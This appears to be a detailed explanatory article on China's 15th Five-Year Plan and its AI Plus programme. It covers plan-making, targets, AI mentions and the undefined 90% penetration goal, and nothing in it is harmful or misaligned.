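# AI Plus in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–2030

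## What a Chinese five-year plan is and how this one was made

The 15th Five-Year Plan is the Chinese government's programme for the country's economy and society from 2026 to 2030. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, approved it on 12 March 2026. Its formal title is the Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development. It runs to about 80,000 Chinese characters and covers subjects ranging from chip-making to nursery places. Artificial intelligence features prominently, chiefly through AI Plus, a government programme for applying AI across the economy, public services and government itself. Hofman (2026), in *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*, counted the main policy terms in the last three plans, and "artificial intelligence" had the highest count.

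China has had five-year plans since 1953. The first ones followed the Soviet model, with planners in Beijing fixing quantities of steel, cattle and grain. Hofman dates the break with that model to the 1990s, after the Communist Party had declared China a "socialist market economy". The Tony Blair Institute points out that the Chinese word for "plan" changed only in 2006, from *jihua* to *guihua*, a shift from prescription towards guidance. English translations use "plan" for both.

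The plan still sets a few physical quantities. Patel (2026), in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate website Carbon Brief, cites crude oil output of around 200 million tonnes a year and 110 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2030. Officials also still restrain particular industries. The *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026) by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's economic planning body, describes steps to regulate crude steel output. But Beijing does not set quotas for software companies or car-parts makers.

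The plan gives such a firm a strong hint about where money and official goodwill will go. The NPC passed a Law on National Development Plans on the same day as the plan. Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026) presents the adopted text alongside its three drafts. Under Article 27 of the law, central government funds go first to the tasks and projects in the plan, and regions and ministries must steer other resources the same way. The plan, in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, includes a commitment to more medium- and long-term lending to manufacturers for innovation and digital upgrading, which is a signal to banks too. Major projects in the plan also get faster approval and priority for land.

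### From the Party's recommendations to the vote, and down again

The Communist Party starts the process. Xi (2025) describes the drafting in *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*. In January 2025 the Political Bureau, the Party's top leadership body, put the new plan on the agenda for that year's autumn meeting, and a drafting group led by Xi started work on 11 February. Six research teams visited 12 provincial-level regions. An online call for opinions drew more than three million comments, which staff condensed into about 1,500 suggestions. A draft went to selected Party members for comment on 4 August, and the group made 218 changes in response.

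The Central Committee adopted the recommendations on 23 October 2025 at its fourth plenum, or full meeting. *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) is an annotated translation of them by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Xi told the plenum that the objectives were "primarily qualitative in nature" and that the necessary figures should follow in the plan itself.

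The government was responsible for supplying those figures. The State Council, China's central government, is in charge of drawing up the plan, and the NDRC drafts it with other ministries. The State Council submitted its draft to the NPC on 5 March 2026, and a week later the delegates approved the plan by 2,758 votes to 1, with two abstentions, according to Wei's NPC Observer newsletter (2026). The final text came out on 13 March. Patel found no significant differences between the draft and the final text on climate and energy; one of the few changes was an added mention of geothermal energy. Any bargaining over the plan seems to have finished before the NPC session opened.

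More documents then follow from the plan:

- **Ministry and sector plans.** Energy officials alone have said they will release five for 2026–2030. The State Council has also issued an action plan on carbon emissions, which, as China Policy's *the carbon-peak endgame* describes, repeats the national plan's 2030 figures and adds an operational roadmap.
- **Provincial plans.** Under Article 36 of the planning law, each province must send its draft to the NDRC for alignment with the national plan before the provincial congress votes on it, and must file the approved version afterwards.
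- **Yearly plans and work reports.** Under Article 23, the State Council breaks the five-year indicators down into annual goals. Economic growth shows how much can be left to this stage. The five-year plan has no growth figure, only a promise to keep growth "within a reasonable range"; the leadership settles a number each December, and the premier announces it in his work report to the NPC in March. For 2026 it is 4.5% to 5%.

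The new law mostly writes down what was already practice. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) argues that it still marks a real shift of power to the centre, because local governments and ministries lose much of their freedom to tweak plans when leaders change. It also finds that the link between plans and budgets is still weak, and that the penalties for unauthorised changes are not detailed enough to be effective.

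A press report of "China's target" for AI may refer to the five-year plan, a ministry's or province's plan, or an official's remark at a press conference. It may also refer to the 2025 Opinions, the State Council's August 2025 document on AI Plus, which predates the plan and has its own goals. These sources carry different weight, and the legislature has voted only on the five-year plan.

### Binding and anticipatory targets

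A table near the front of the plan lists its 20 main indicators. Eight are binding, meaning that the government must meet them. Ministries and provinces divide the work on these so that somebody is responsible for each part. The other 12 are anticipatory, meaning that the government expects the economy to reach them, mostly through the decisions of firms and households. Officials are supposed to help with favourable policies and laws. According to China Policy, both types date from the 11th plan, for 2006–2010.

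The eight binding indicators and the three under the heading of innovation are as follows.

| Indicator | Latest figure in the plan | Target | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of research and development (R&D) spending, after inflation | 9.1% (2025) | above 7% a year | Anticipatory |
| High-value invention patents per 10,000 people | 16 (2025) | above 22 by 2030 | Anticipatory |
| Core industries of the digital economy, share of GDP | 10.5% (2024) | 12.5% by 2030 | Anticipatory |
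| Average schooling of the working-age population | 11.3 years (2025) | 11.7 years by 2030 | Binding |
| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP | 17.7% (2021–2025) | 17% over 2026–2030 | Binding |
| Non-fossil share of energy consumption | 21.7% (2025) | 25% by 2030 | Binding |
| Fine particulate pollution (PM2.5) in cities, micrograms per cubic metre | 28 (2025) | below 27 by 2030 | Binding |
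| Surface water of Grade III quality or better | 80% (2025) | 85% by 2030 | Binding |
| Forest coverage | 25.1% (2024) | 25.8% by 2030 | Binding |
| Grain production capacity | 695 million tonnes (2025) | about 725 million tonnes by 2030 | Binding |
| Energy production capacity, in standard coal | 5.13 billion tonnes (2025) | 5.8 billion tonnes by 2030 | Binding |

The remaining nine, all anticipatory, cover economic growth, labour productivity, urbanisation, unemployment, household income, medical staff, nursing beds, nursery enrolment and life expectancy.

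State broadcaster CGTN (2025) described binding targets as commitments that the government generally does not revise downwards, and said that the NPC's Standing Committee reviews any change. Under Article 21 of the planning law, however, every adjustment to the plan needs the Party leadership's consent and then the Standing Committee's approval, whether or not it affects a binding target. In practice, binding targets differ from other targets in who is accountable for meeting them.

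None of the 20 indicators is about AI. R&D spending is related, but it covers every field of research, so money spent on a drug trial counts the same as money spent on an AI system. The target is also not very demanding. Spending grew by 9.1% in 2025 and stood at 2.8% of GDP. If it now grew by exactly 7% a year, and the economy by the 4.5% to 5% set for 2026, it would reach about 3.1% of GDP in 2030. The digital economy's core industries are roughly the businesses that make digital equipment, software and online services. They include AI companies, but also phone makers and telecoms operators, so their share of GDP could rise a good deal without much contribution from AI.

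The planners may have left AI out because there is no agreed way to measure its use. Hofman similarly suggests that total factor productivity (how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital together) is absent because statisticians struggle to measure it precisely, even though leaders call it a key objective.

AI appears in the chapters instead, and readers need a few terms to follow them. An AI model is a program that developers train by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using large amounts of data until it does a task well. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained mainly on text. Training a model and running it for users both take computing power. Official Chinese totals for computing power are in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (a one followed by 18 zeros) calculations a second. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can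 download and run. Chinese documents usually call these models "open-source", and the Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known developer of them. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks with several steps, such as finding a set of invoices, checking them and filing the results. Embodied AI acts through a physical body such as a robot.

### How the Party judges officials against the plan

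In Hofman's account, the national indicators feed into individual officials' performance targets, and meeting those is "key for promotion". This is the usual explanation of why a very large bureaucracy acts on a plan without quotas. The economist Zhou Li'an of Peking University describes the system as a tournament in which local leaders compete for promotion on simple numbers. For decades the most important of these was economic growth. According to the Lowy Institute's *Chinese ambassador’s rosy pitch masks Xi’s top-down power play*, Chinese economists complained of "GDP worship", in which officials invested mindlessly to hit targets and left debt and pollution behind.

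Zhou argues that the contest now has many goals, and that a serious environmental or safety failure can ruin an official's career whatever else they have achieved. Some officials respond by excelling at every goal, while others "lie flat" and do as little as possible. In 2026 the Party began a campaign to make officials value durable results over showy projects, starting with leaders at the county level and above.

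The formal link between plan results and officials' careers is looser than the tournament picture suggests. Under Article 34 of the planning law, a region's or ministry's record on the plan is an "important reference" for judging how well it has done its duties, which leaves superiors plenty of room for discretion. For appointments, the plan's own chapter on officials makes political commitment the "primary criterion". When Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, urged tying plan results to officials' evaluations, China Policy remarked that such calls had been made "so many times" before. The repeated calls suggest that the link is still weak. The national table also sets no figure for AI, so an ambitious mayor has a fairly free choice of what to show his superiors.

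### How earlier plans turned out

Chinese governments meet most of their plan targets, and the share they meet has risen. *National Targets*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 14 of 22 numerical targets met in the 2001–2005 plan, 20 of 23 in the next and all 28 in the 2011–2015 plan. Some of that success comes from setting low targets. Economic growth in 2011–2015 averaged 7.9% a year against a target of 7.0%, according to S&P Global (2021), and the margins in the previous two plans were much wider.

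Counts of missed targets also depend on who is counting. Yin Zhongqing, a senior member of the NPC's financial and economic committee, said the 2011–2015 plan had missed one target, the South China Morning Post reported. R&D spending reached 2.1% of GDP, against a goal of 2.2%. The next plan also missed its R&D goal, with spending at 2.4% of GDP in 2020 against a goal of 2.5%, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fails to meet research spending goal* (2021). *Why the Growth of China's Input in Research and Development* (Jia and Wang, 2020), written for the State Council's own think tank, attributes the shortfall to a sharp slowdown in the growth of R&D spending after 2014. The 2021–2025 plan instead aimed for R&D spending to grow 7% a year, as Times Higher Education reported in *Spending hiked as China aims for scientific self-sufficiency* (2021). The new plan also sets a growth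 goal for R&D spending, which is the target closest to AI in its table. China narrowly missed an earlier version of this target twice, but spending has risen a good deal since.

Carbon emissions are a more troubling case because the measure changed. The 2021–2025 plan had a binding target to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 18%. Midway through, the NDRC reported that 16 of the plan's 20 main goals were on track and that carbon was among the four that lagged, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's economic, social development under 14th 5-year plan on track*. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, added up the official yearly figures and got a cut of 12.4% over the five years. The new plan, published in March 2026, gives a cut of 17.7% for the same period, and its drafters declared the old plan's main objectives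 accomplished.

The difference came from a change in which emissions are counted. A footnote in the government's latest statistical report suggests that the measure now includes emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making, which had been falling along with construction. It appears to exclude the coal and oil that chemical plants use as raw material, a use that had been growing fast. When Myllyvirta tried to reproduce the new figure on that basis, about 380 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year remained unexplained. The government had not published the new definition when his analysis came out in May 2026.

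## What AI Plus is and how it became central to the plan

AI Plus is the Chinese government's programme to bring AI into everyday use in factories, farms, laboratories, schools, clinics and government offices. Officials put "AI+" in front of a field, as in "AI+ science and technology", and then list ways AI should change it. The programme's main text is the 2025 Opinions, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It sets no budget and requires ministries and provinces to work out their own measures to suit local conditions.

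### From Internet Plus to AI Plus

The "Plus" formula dates from March 2015, when Premier Li Keqiang announced "Internet Plus" in his work report. In July the State Council issued guiding opinions that applied it to 11 areas, including manufacturing, farming, finance and logistics. The idea was that traditional industries would become more productive by going online. AI was the last of the 11 areas, included mainly as a technology for Chinese companies to develop and put into products such as smart-home devices, cars and robots.

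In July 2017, the State Council issued a national plan devoted to AI, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan covered the use of AI in industry and cities at length, but its headline figures were for the size of the AI industry, so they would rise with AI companies' sales regardless of how customers used the products.

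Premier Li Qiang introduced AI Plus with a brief mention in his March 2024 work report, a little over a year after OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a rush among Chinese companies to build chatbots. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, Li added large models, phones and computers with built-in AI, and embodied AI in his 2025 report. In his 2026 report, he called for faster adoption of AI agents and praised Chinese open-weight models.

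The slogan became a full policy on 21 August 2025, when the State Council completed the Opinions, which it published five days later. Unlike the 2017 plan, the Opinions have headline goals for use. The penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In October the Party's recommendations for the five-year plan included an instruction to carry out AI Plus in full, and the plan repeats it.

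AI Safety in China found that many phrases in the plan match the Opinions almost word for word. The plan therefore contains little new AI policy. Inclusion in the plan in March 2026 gave AI Plus a higher rank, and with it the plan's priority for central funds. The State Council can replace its own opinions at any time but cannot change the plan alone.

### The six areas and eight supports in the 2025 Opinions

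The State Council addressed the Opinions to all provincial governments and ministries. The six areas of application are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. They are divided into 17 numbered items, and industry has the most, with four. The Opinions cover subjects as varied as crop breeding, farm drones, job training, emotional companionship, bidding for public contracts and the national carbon market.

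Eight supporting capabilities follow. They are the things that China would need in order to apply AI on this scale:

- **Models.** Research on new model designs and cheaper ways to train and run them, plus a system for testing what models can do.
- **Data.** High-quality datasets, copyright rules suited to AI, and ways of paying the people and firms that supply data.
- **Computing power.** AI chips, very large computing clusters, and a national network that makes more use of data centres in the west of the country, where land and electricity are cheaper.
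- **Conditions for applying AI.** National pilot bases, shared platforms for whole industries, and management rules that tolerate failed trials.
- **Open source.** Support for developer communities. Universities may count contributions to open-source projects towards students' course credits and staff achievements.
- **People.** AI education at every level, and share options to help companies attract and keep specialists.
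- **Policy, money and law.** Long-term investment funds, government purchasing and work on legislation.
- **Safety and security.** Monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

The NDRC coordinates the programme, and no other ministry has a named task in the August 2025 document. The document sets out what Beijing wanted more of, but contains no spending figure and very little about who would pay.

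### Part Four and Box 10 of the plan

The plan deals with AI mainly in Part Four, on "Digital China", which has three of the plan's 62 chapters.

In the EUCLERA translation, Chapter 12 covers the supply of computing power, models and data. The government will study the case for very large computing clusters. It will encourage general-purpose language models and models for single industries and, in cautious wording, explore paths towards general AI. The measures on data are more specific and include a national ledger of data resources, rules on the use of training data, and high-quality datasets for sectors including energy, transport, manufacturing, education, healthcare and finance.

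Chapter 13 is about using the technology, and it opens with the instruction to carry out AI Plus in full. The government will build national AI innovation hubs and pilot bases where firms can try out AI applications before using them at scale. It will help small and medium-sized companies go digital, and government offices will cautiously introduce large language models. The chapter also has a line on strengthening AI's capacity to create jobs, and a line in Chapter 41, in the part of the plan on incomes and welfare, covers dealing with the effects of AI and other new technologies on employment. The drafters seem to expect AI to both create and destroy jobs, but they give no estimate of either.

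Chapter 14 covers data ownership and pricing, AI regulation, and international cooperation, which may include building computing facilities outside mainland China.

Box 10, at the end of Chapter 13 of the plan, summarizes AI Plus. It lists the same six areas as the Opinions, in the same order. The table gives an example from each document.

| Area | Example from the 2025 Opinions | Measure in Box 10 of the plan |
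|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Open, shared scientific datasets | Research platforms with AI built in |
| Industry | Companies build AI into their strategy, structure and processes | AI to forecast output from new energy sources and help regulate the power system |
| Consumption | Connected cars, smart wearables and household devices | AI experience centres for consumers |
| People's well-being | Virtual teachers and AI study partners | AI-assisted diagnosis in primary-level health institutions |
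| Governance | Government services that handle paperwork from start to finish | AI in workplace safety regulation and disaster relief |
| Global cooperation | Help for developing countries to build up AI capabilities | A World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization |

The drafters added the energy examples. They removed a passage on research methods in philosophy and the social sciences, and took law off the list of service industries that should adopt AI agents.

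The last row is the only one where an outsider could easily check whether the government had kept its promise, by seeing whether the international organisation exists. In the other five areas, most of the verbs are "promote", "explore" and "expand". Part Four sets no numerical targets, and the 70% and 90% goals appear only in the Opinions.

Planners do give figures for other digital projects. NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft NON FINAL* (2026), the Chinese draft that went to the legislature, includes 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G and a million ports for faster fibre broadband. Such equipment is easy to count, but it is much harder to determine how many clinics have "expanded" their use of AI diagnosis or whether patients have benefited.

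### A policy for users as well as makers

A government that only wanted strong AI companies could fund their research, subsidise their chips and buy their products. The plan includes measures of this sort in Box 8, on frontier research, which covers high-performance AI chips and the basic software needed to run them. Much of Chapter 12 addresses the same needs.

AI Plus is also aimed at the customers for AI. Under the Opinions, manufacturers should train all their staff to use AI and record their experts' knowledge in a reusable form. Farmers should get AI tools for managing production and risk. The plan adds cheaper computing for small and medium-sized firms. The rules on tolerating failed trials also matter to customers, because a state hospital manager has more to fear from buying an AI system that turns out to be useless than from buying nothing.

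MERICS, a research institute in Berlin, likewise reads AI Plus as a bet that AI's main value lies in its application, above all in industry and business. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, describes an older problem that helps explain this emphasis on using AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert comments on the plan, he writes that state-run universities and institutes make a much greater share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, so the companies that know the market are often not the ones making the discoveries. The previous plan called only once for strengthening companies' role in innovation, while the new one gives the subject a chapter. Murphy takes this as a tacit admission that the problem has got worse. On this reading, AI Plus is one of several attempts to move technology from laboratories into companies.

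The distinction between AI makers and users is blurry. When a factory buys an AI inspection system, an AI company makes a sale. The consumption entry in Box 10 reads largely like a product list for manufacturers: AI phones and computers, robots, and companionship apps. Officials who want quick results may also find it easier to attract an AI company to their city than to get many existing firms to change how they work.

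The distinction still matters for judging the programme. If AI Plus works as intended, most of the benefit should appear as higher output or lower costs in ordinary businesses, where statisticians will struggle to separate it from other influences. AI companies' sales are easier to measure but are weaker evidence of whether the policy has succeeded.

### What changed from the 2021 plan

The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the NPC approved in March 2021, also put AI first in a list of seven frontier research fields, ahead of quantum information and integrated circuits. AI is first again in Box 8 of the new plan, which lists eight fields.

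AI's place in the economy has changed much more. In 2021 it was one of seven "key industries" of the digital economy, alongside others such as cloud computing, blockchain and virtual reality. AI Safety in China describes a shift from treating AI mainly as a field of research to putting it to productive use. The new plan is also unusually technical. It names AI agents, swarm intelligence and multimodal AI, which works with images and sound as well as text.

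Part of the change is relabelling. The 2021 plan devoted a part to Digital China, with a box of ten "digital application scenarios" that included smart manufacturing, smart farming, smart education and smart government. Several of them return in Box 10 of the new plan with "AI+" in front. Some cities that spent the last five years installing sensors and online services under the old heading will probably continue the same work under the new one.

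Two outside events suggest, however, that the change is more than relabelling. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute points out in the DigiChina forum that officials drafted the 2021 plan before generative AI became the main field of technological competition, and before the sweeping American controls on chip exports that began in 2022. Planners in 2021 could not have planned for AI agents in accounting departments, and they had less pressing reasons to treat chips, models and applications as a single problem.

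### How often the plan mentions AI

A simpler measure of the change is how often each plan mentions AI. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post article, counts 52 mentions in the draft plan and 11 in its predecessor. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, also counts 52 in the new plan but only six in the old one. He concludes in the DigiChina forum that AI has gone from "a sideshow" to a key part of the government's ambitions. AI Safety in China counts 30 mentions in the new plan.

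The lower count, 30 rather than 52, leaves out the boxes. Outside them, the Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), appears exactly 30 times in the approved Chinese text, Xinhua's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*. Part Four has 23 of these uses, the part on foreign trade and diplomacy has three, the part on science has two, and the parts on the domestic market and on incomes and welfare have one each.

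The boxes should account for the other 22. The term appears three times in Box 8 of the draft. It appears 21 times in EUCLERA's English version of Box 10, but two of those, "AI agents" and "human–AI collaborative", probably translate Chinese expressions that do not contain the term. That leaves 19, and 30 plus 3 plus 19 is 52. The exact match may be partly luck, because translators add and drop words and other boxes might contain the term too, but the boxes clearly make up most of the gap. A text search will miss these mentions in any version of the plan where the boxes are images.

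The two figures for 2021 are harder to explain, since neither Chorzempa nor the newspaper gives a method. AI was a heading in two of the 2021 plan's boxes, so leaving out the boxes would lower the count. If Chorzempa got six this way, he compared a count without boxes to one with them, which exaggerates the increase. A like-for-like comparison would show a rise from 11 to 52 or from six to 30, both roughly fivefold, rather than the nearly ninefold rise from six to 52.

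The new plan is also longer, with about 80,000 Chinese characters compared with more than 63,000 in the 2021 plan, according to the journal China Leadership Monitor. By the newspaper's counts, mentions of AI still rose nearly fourfold relative to length, from about 1.7 to 6.5 per 10,000 characters.

The count is a much weaker guide to what the government will do. Seven of the mentions in Box 10 are just the title and the six headings. A passing reference to AI in the handling of public tenders counts as much as the order to carry out AI Plus across the economy. The section of Chapter 12 on computing facilities is largely about the machines that train and run AI models, but it adds nothing to the count because it uses a shorter word for "intelligent computing" instead of the counted term.

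Comparisons with other words can also mislead. Chapter 51, a single paragraph on national security, uses the word for "security" 19 times, almost two-thirds as many times as the whole plan mentions AI outside the boxes. This mostly reflects how Chinese officials write about security. Comparing mentions of AI in the two plans is safer, because both are the same kind of document from the same ministry. The comparison is good evidence that AI has moved up the leadership's agenda, but it does not show how much money will follow.

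### Whether AI organises the rest of the plan

Triolo goes further than the word counters, arguing that AI has gone from being one priority sector among many to being "the organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. He points out that the plan connects computing power, models and data with industry, culture, public services and government. He also notes that big Chinese banks were increasing their lending to technology firms in March 2026, with some aiming for growth of around 30%, and that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025.

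In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati similarly writes that Beijing treats AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. She warns that an all-in bet on AI may not succeed.

Triolo's description is accurate for Part Four. The part's three chapters run from chips and data to uses and rules, and they make sense only as one scheme. But Part Four takes up about six of the roughly 135 pages in the draft from NPC Observer, or about 4%. Outside the boxes, 13 of the plan's 18 parts do not mention AI. Many of these have no reason to, because they cover subjects such as flood defences or the future of Macau.

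Part Two, the plan's main statement of industrial policy, is one of the parts where AI Plus should matter most, but the term does not appear there in Xinhua's text. Its stated aim is to build a modern industrial system with advanced manufacturing as the backbone, and it covers steel, ships, machine tools, aircraft and batteries in some detail. Chapter 8 lists six fields in which the government will take "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on the list, though it depends on at least two of these fields.

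Farming, schools and hospitals all feature in Box 10 and have their own chapters elsewhere, but those chapters do not mention AI outside the boxes either. The farming chapter sets a target for machinery to do more than 80% of ploughing, sowing and harvesting by 2030. If the plan were really organised around AI, some of these chapters would presumably explain what it should do for a wheat farmer or a village doctor.

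However, Part Two opens by naming three directions for industry, and "intelligent" comes first, ahead of "green" and "integrated". The same adjective also appears in the terms for smart manufacturing and intelligent driving, and the list of future industries includes embodied AI. Ministries will also write detailed AI plans for their own sectors, so AI may still be used in a sector even if its chapter in the national plan doesn't mention it.

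Triolo's phrase therefore fits the plan's digital policy better than its industrial policy. The chapters on industry still centre on manufacturing. They aim to keep its share of the economy large, move it up-market and make it less dependent on foreign suppliers, with AI as one of the main tools. The bank loans that Triolo cites are consistent with this reading, because they went to technology firms in general, and a maker of bearings or battery materials could qualify as easily as an AI company.

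## The 90 percent target and what it measures

Some news reports on the five-year plan mention a goal of integrating AI into 90% of China's economy by 2030. A South China Morning Post story, which The Star reprinted in March 2026, correctly attributes this goal to AI Plus in its third paragraph. But because the story is about the plan, a reader could easily mistake the number for one of the plan's own targets.

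The 90 percent target comes from the 2025 Opinions, in which the State Council called for new-generation smart devices, AI agents and the like to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A penetration rate is the share of some group, such as people or firms, that uses a technology. The State Council did not specify the group in the sentences that set these targets. For 2035, it set no percentage, only the aim of having fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society".

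The five-year plan does not include the 90% goal anywhere, even in its main indicators or its part on AI. In Xinhua's Chinese text, the term for penetration rate, *pujilü* (普及率), does not appear in any of the 62 chapters. The only 90% figure in them is for clean surface water, in a passage on the achievements of the previous five years. The plan mentions smart devices and AI agents but gives no numbers for them. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) also gives no percentage in its summary of the premier's March 2026 work report.

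The drafters probably left the target out deliberately, since they took so much other wording from the Opinions. A main indicator in the plan needs a starting value, and that would have been hard to supply for a rate with no published definition.

### The Chinese wording

In the Chinese text of the Opinions, the goal for 2030 is 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超90%. Word for word, this is "new-generation smart terminals, agents *deng yingyong* penetration rate exceeds 90%". "Terminals" are devices people use directly, such as AI phones, connected cars and robots.

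The two words left in Chinese are hard to translate. *Deng* (等) means "and so on", so the list is open-ended. *Yingyong* (应用) can mean either "applications" or "use". Under the first reading, the goal covers AI applications in general, with devices and agents as examples, so a chatbot or inspection software could count. The second reading is narrower, because the goal would then measure how widely people use devices, agents and similar products.

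English versions differ accordingly. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, chose the broad reading, "AI applications such as intelligent terminals and agents". CSET's translation of the State Council's text omits *deng yingyong* and mentions only devices and agents, as does China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), a summary on the government's website. CSET's translation also uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese term is the same both times, so the two targets use the same measure.

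Officials in Chongqing, a province-level city in the south-west, seem to have attached little importance to *yingyong*. The city's action plan of December 2025 gives local versions of the goal for 2026 and 2027 in consecutive sentences, and omits the word from the first. This is slight evidence for the narrower reading, but it doesn't help settle the bigger problem of what the 90% is a share of.

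### Five ways to read the goal

The goal could mean that 90% of devices, such as phones, cars and computers, will be "new-generation" models. The result would then depend on whether officials count the devices sold in a given year or all those in use. This choice would matter more for cars than for phones because people keep cars far longer. This reading makes little sense for agents, which are software and have no fixed stock from which to calculate a share.

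The goal could mean that **90% of people** will use at least one such device or agent. The Chinese term, *pujilü*, fits this reading well because it is also the usual word for the share of the population that is online. The goal is fairly easy if a phone with a built-in AI assistant is enough, since people will meet it by replacing their old phones, but extremely demanding if people have to use an agent. *China's digital push accelerates* (Li, 2026) quotes Han Xia, a senior official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as saying in July 2026 that the agent industry was "entering a strategic window for large-scale application this year". At that point, about a year and a half remained to reach 70%.

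The goal could be for 90% of companies to use AI, although the passage that sets the percentages does not mention companies. The Opinions' section on services calls for the spread of smart devices and agents in finance, law, logistics and other industries, so the policy is clearly aimed at business users as well as consumers.

The Opinions set "broad and deep integration" in the six priority areas of AI Plus as a separate goal, immediately before the 70% target. Lin (2025) merges the two in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, writing that AI applications in the six areas would reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. One of the areas is global cooperation, where it is hard to see what 70% adoption would mean.

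The newspaper version of the target, 90% of economic output, has the least support in the text. To check it, statisticians would have to work out how much of GDP comes from activities that use AI. The Opinions set a separate 2030 goal for the economy, with no number attached, that the "intelligent economy" should become a major source of growth. A hotel whose receptionist carries an AI phone might count towards a penetration rate, but few people would say the hotel had integrated AI into its business.

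The wording best supports reading the target as the share of people or organisations that use at least one smart device, agent or similar product. That share would show how widely AI has spread, but very little about how much each user does with it.

### One hundred factories, three rates

A hypothetical industrial district with 100 factories shows how much the definition matters. Eighty of the factories use AI for something, such as drafting emails with a chatbot or reading number plates at the gate. Thirty of those 80 use AI in production, for example to spot scratches on finished parts. In five of those 30, an AI agent plans the week's work, orders materials and changes the schedule when a delivery is late.

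| Question to the factory | Factories answering yes | Penetration rate |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone here use AI? | 80 | 80% |
| Does AI do a job on a production line? | 30 | 30% |
| Does an AI agent run a process with several steps? | 5 | 5% |

All three rates are accurate. A mayor who wants to report success will ask the first question. A company that sells agents may prefer the third, because it shows that many potential customers remain.

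The result also depends on which factories a survey covers. If 38 of the 40 largest factories use AI in some way, and 42 of the other 60 do, a survey of the large factories gives 95% and a survey of the small ones gives 70%. The result changes again if statisticians measure the share of output or workers instead of factories. If the five factories with agents make 35% of the district's goods, weighting by output raises the lowest rate in the table from 5% to 35%. If 1,600 of the district's 20,000 workers use AI in their jobs, the rate among workers is 8%, although 80% of the factories use AI.

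The count also depends on the period it covers. A factory that tried a chatbot last spring and gave up might still answer yes to the first question. An official method would have to settle these issues before anyone could say whether China had reached 70% or 90%.

### The missing starting figure in Chongqing

Local plans may show how to measure the target, since provinces have to turn national goals into something their own officials can report on. Chongqing's December 2025 action plan aims for more than 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national deadline, and more than 80% in 2027.

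In July 2026 the Chongqing municipal government followed this with a full AI plan, the *15th Five-Year Plan for AI Development* (2026). The eighth of the 13 indicators in its table is the penetration rate of new-generation AI devices, agents and similar applications, with an anticipatory target of 90% by 2030. The table shows a dash for the 2025 value.

The same table does give 2025 figures for things that are easier to count: 392 AI companies, 85 high-quality datasets and 30 "comprehensive scenarios" for AI Plus. The document ends with a promise to set up a system for monitoring key AI indicators, "in line with national arrangements". Chongqing published no starting figure and was still planning the system that might produce one almost a year after the Opinions came out, and halfway through the year in which it had promised to pass 70%.

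Its officials may have had an estimate that they chose not to publish. A simpler explanation is that Beijing had not yet told them how to measure the rate. Officials risk little by setting an ambitious target when the measure is undefined, and it looks good to their superiors.

China has the means to measure AI use better. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the official body that surveys internet use, has published statistics since 1997 and does so twice a year. Its latest survey, CNNIC's *57th Statistical Report on China's Internet Development* (2026), also covers generative AI and small and medium-sized companies. The National Bureau of Statistics has a reporting system for the digital economy, which it updated in January 2026. Companies that refuse to supply data, or supply false data, face fines of up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. Statisticians could add a few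 standard questions about AI devices and agents to either the survey or the reporting system, and the answers would be much more useful than a percentage without a definition.

### The NDRC's figure of more than 80%

The most prominent official figure so far is an overall AI penetration rate of more than 80% in China's "key industries", according to NDRC data in Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (1 December 2026).

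The NDRC's figure exceeds the 2027 goal a year early, but it covers AI in general, while the goal is for devices, agents and similar products. AI in general can include image-recognition systems that factories installed years before ChatGPT was released. The figure also covers only key industries, which the article does not list. If officials chose industries where AI was already common, a high rate would be expected.

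The article also does not explain what the 80% is a share of. It could be the share of firms that use AI, or an average of the rates for each industry. It could even be the share of industries in which at least some firms use AI, which would be very easy to achieve.

Other official remarks from the same weeks suggest that the 80% includes a lot of light use. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China had built more than 10,000 "advanced-level" smart factories. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that these factories widely use AI to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults. They are a small minority of China's hundreds of thousands of factories. Many others probably use AI without having the official grade, so both figures can be right. They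 would then roughly match the first and second rows of the invented table.

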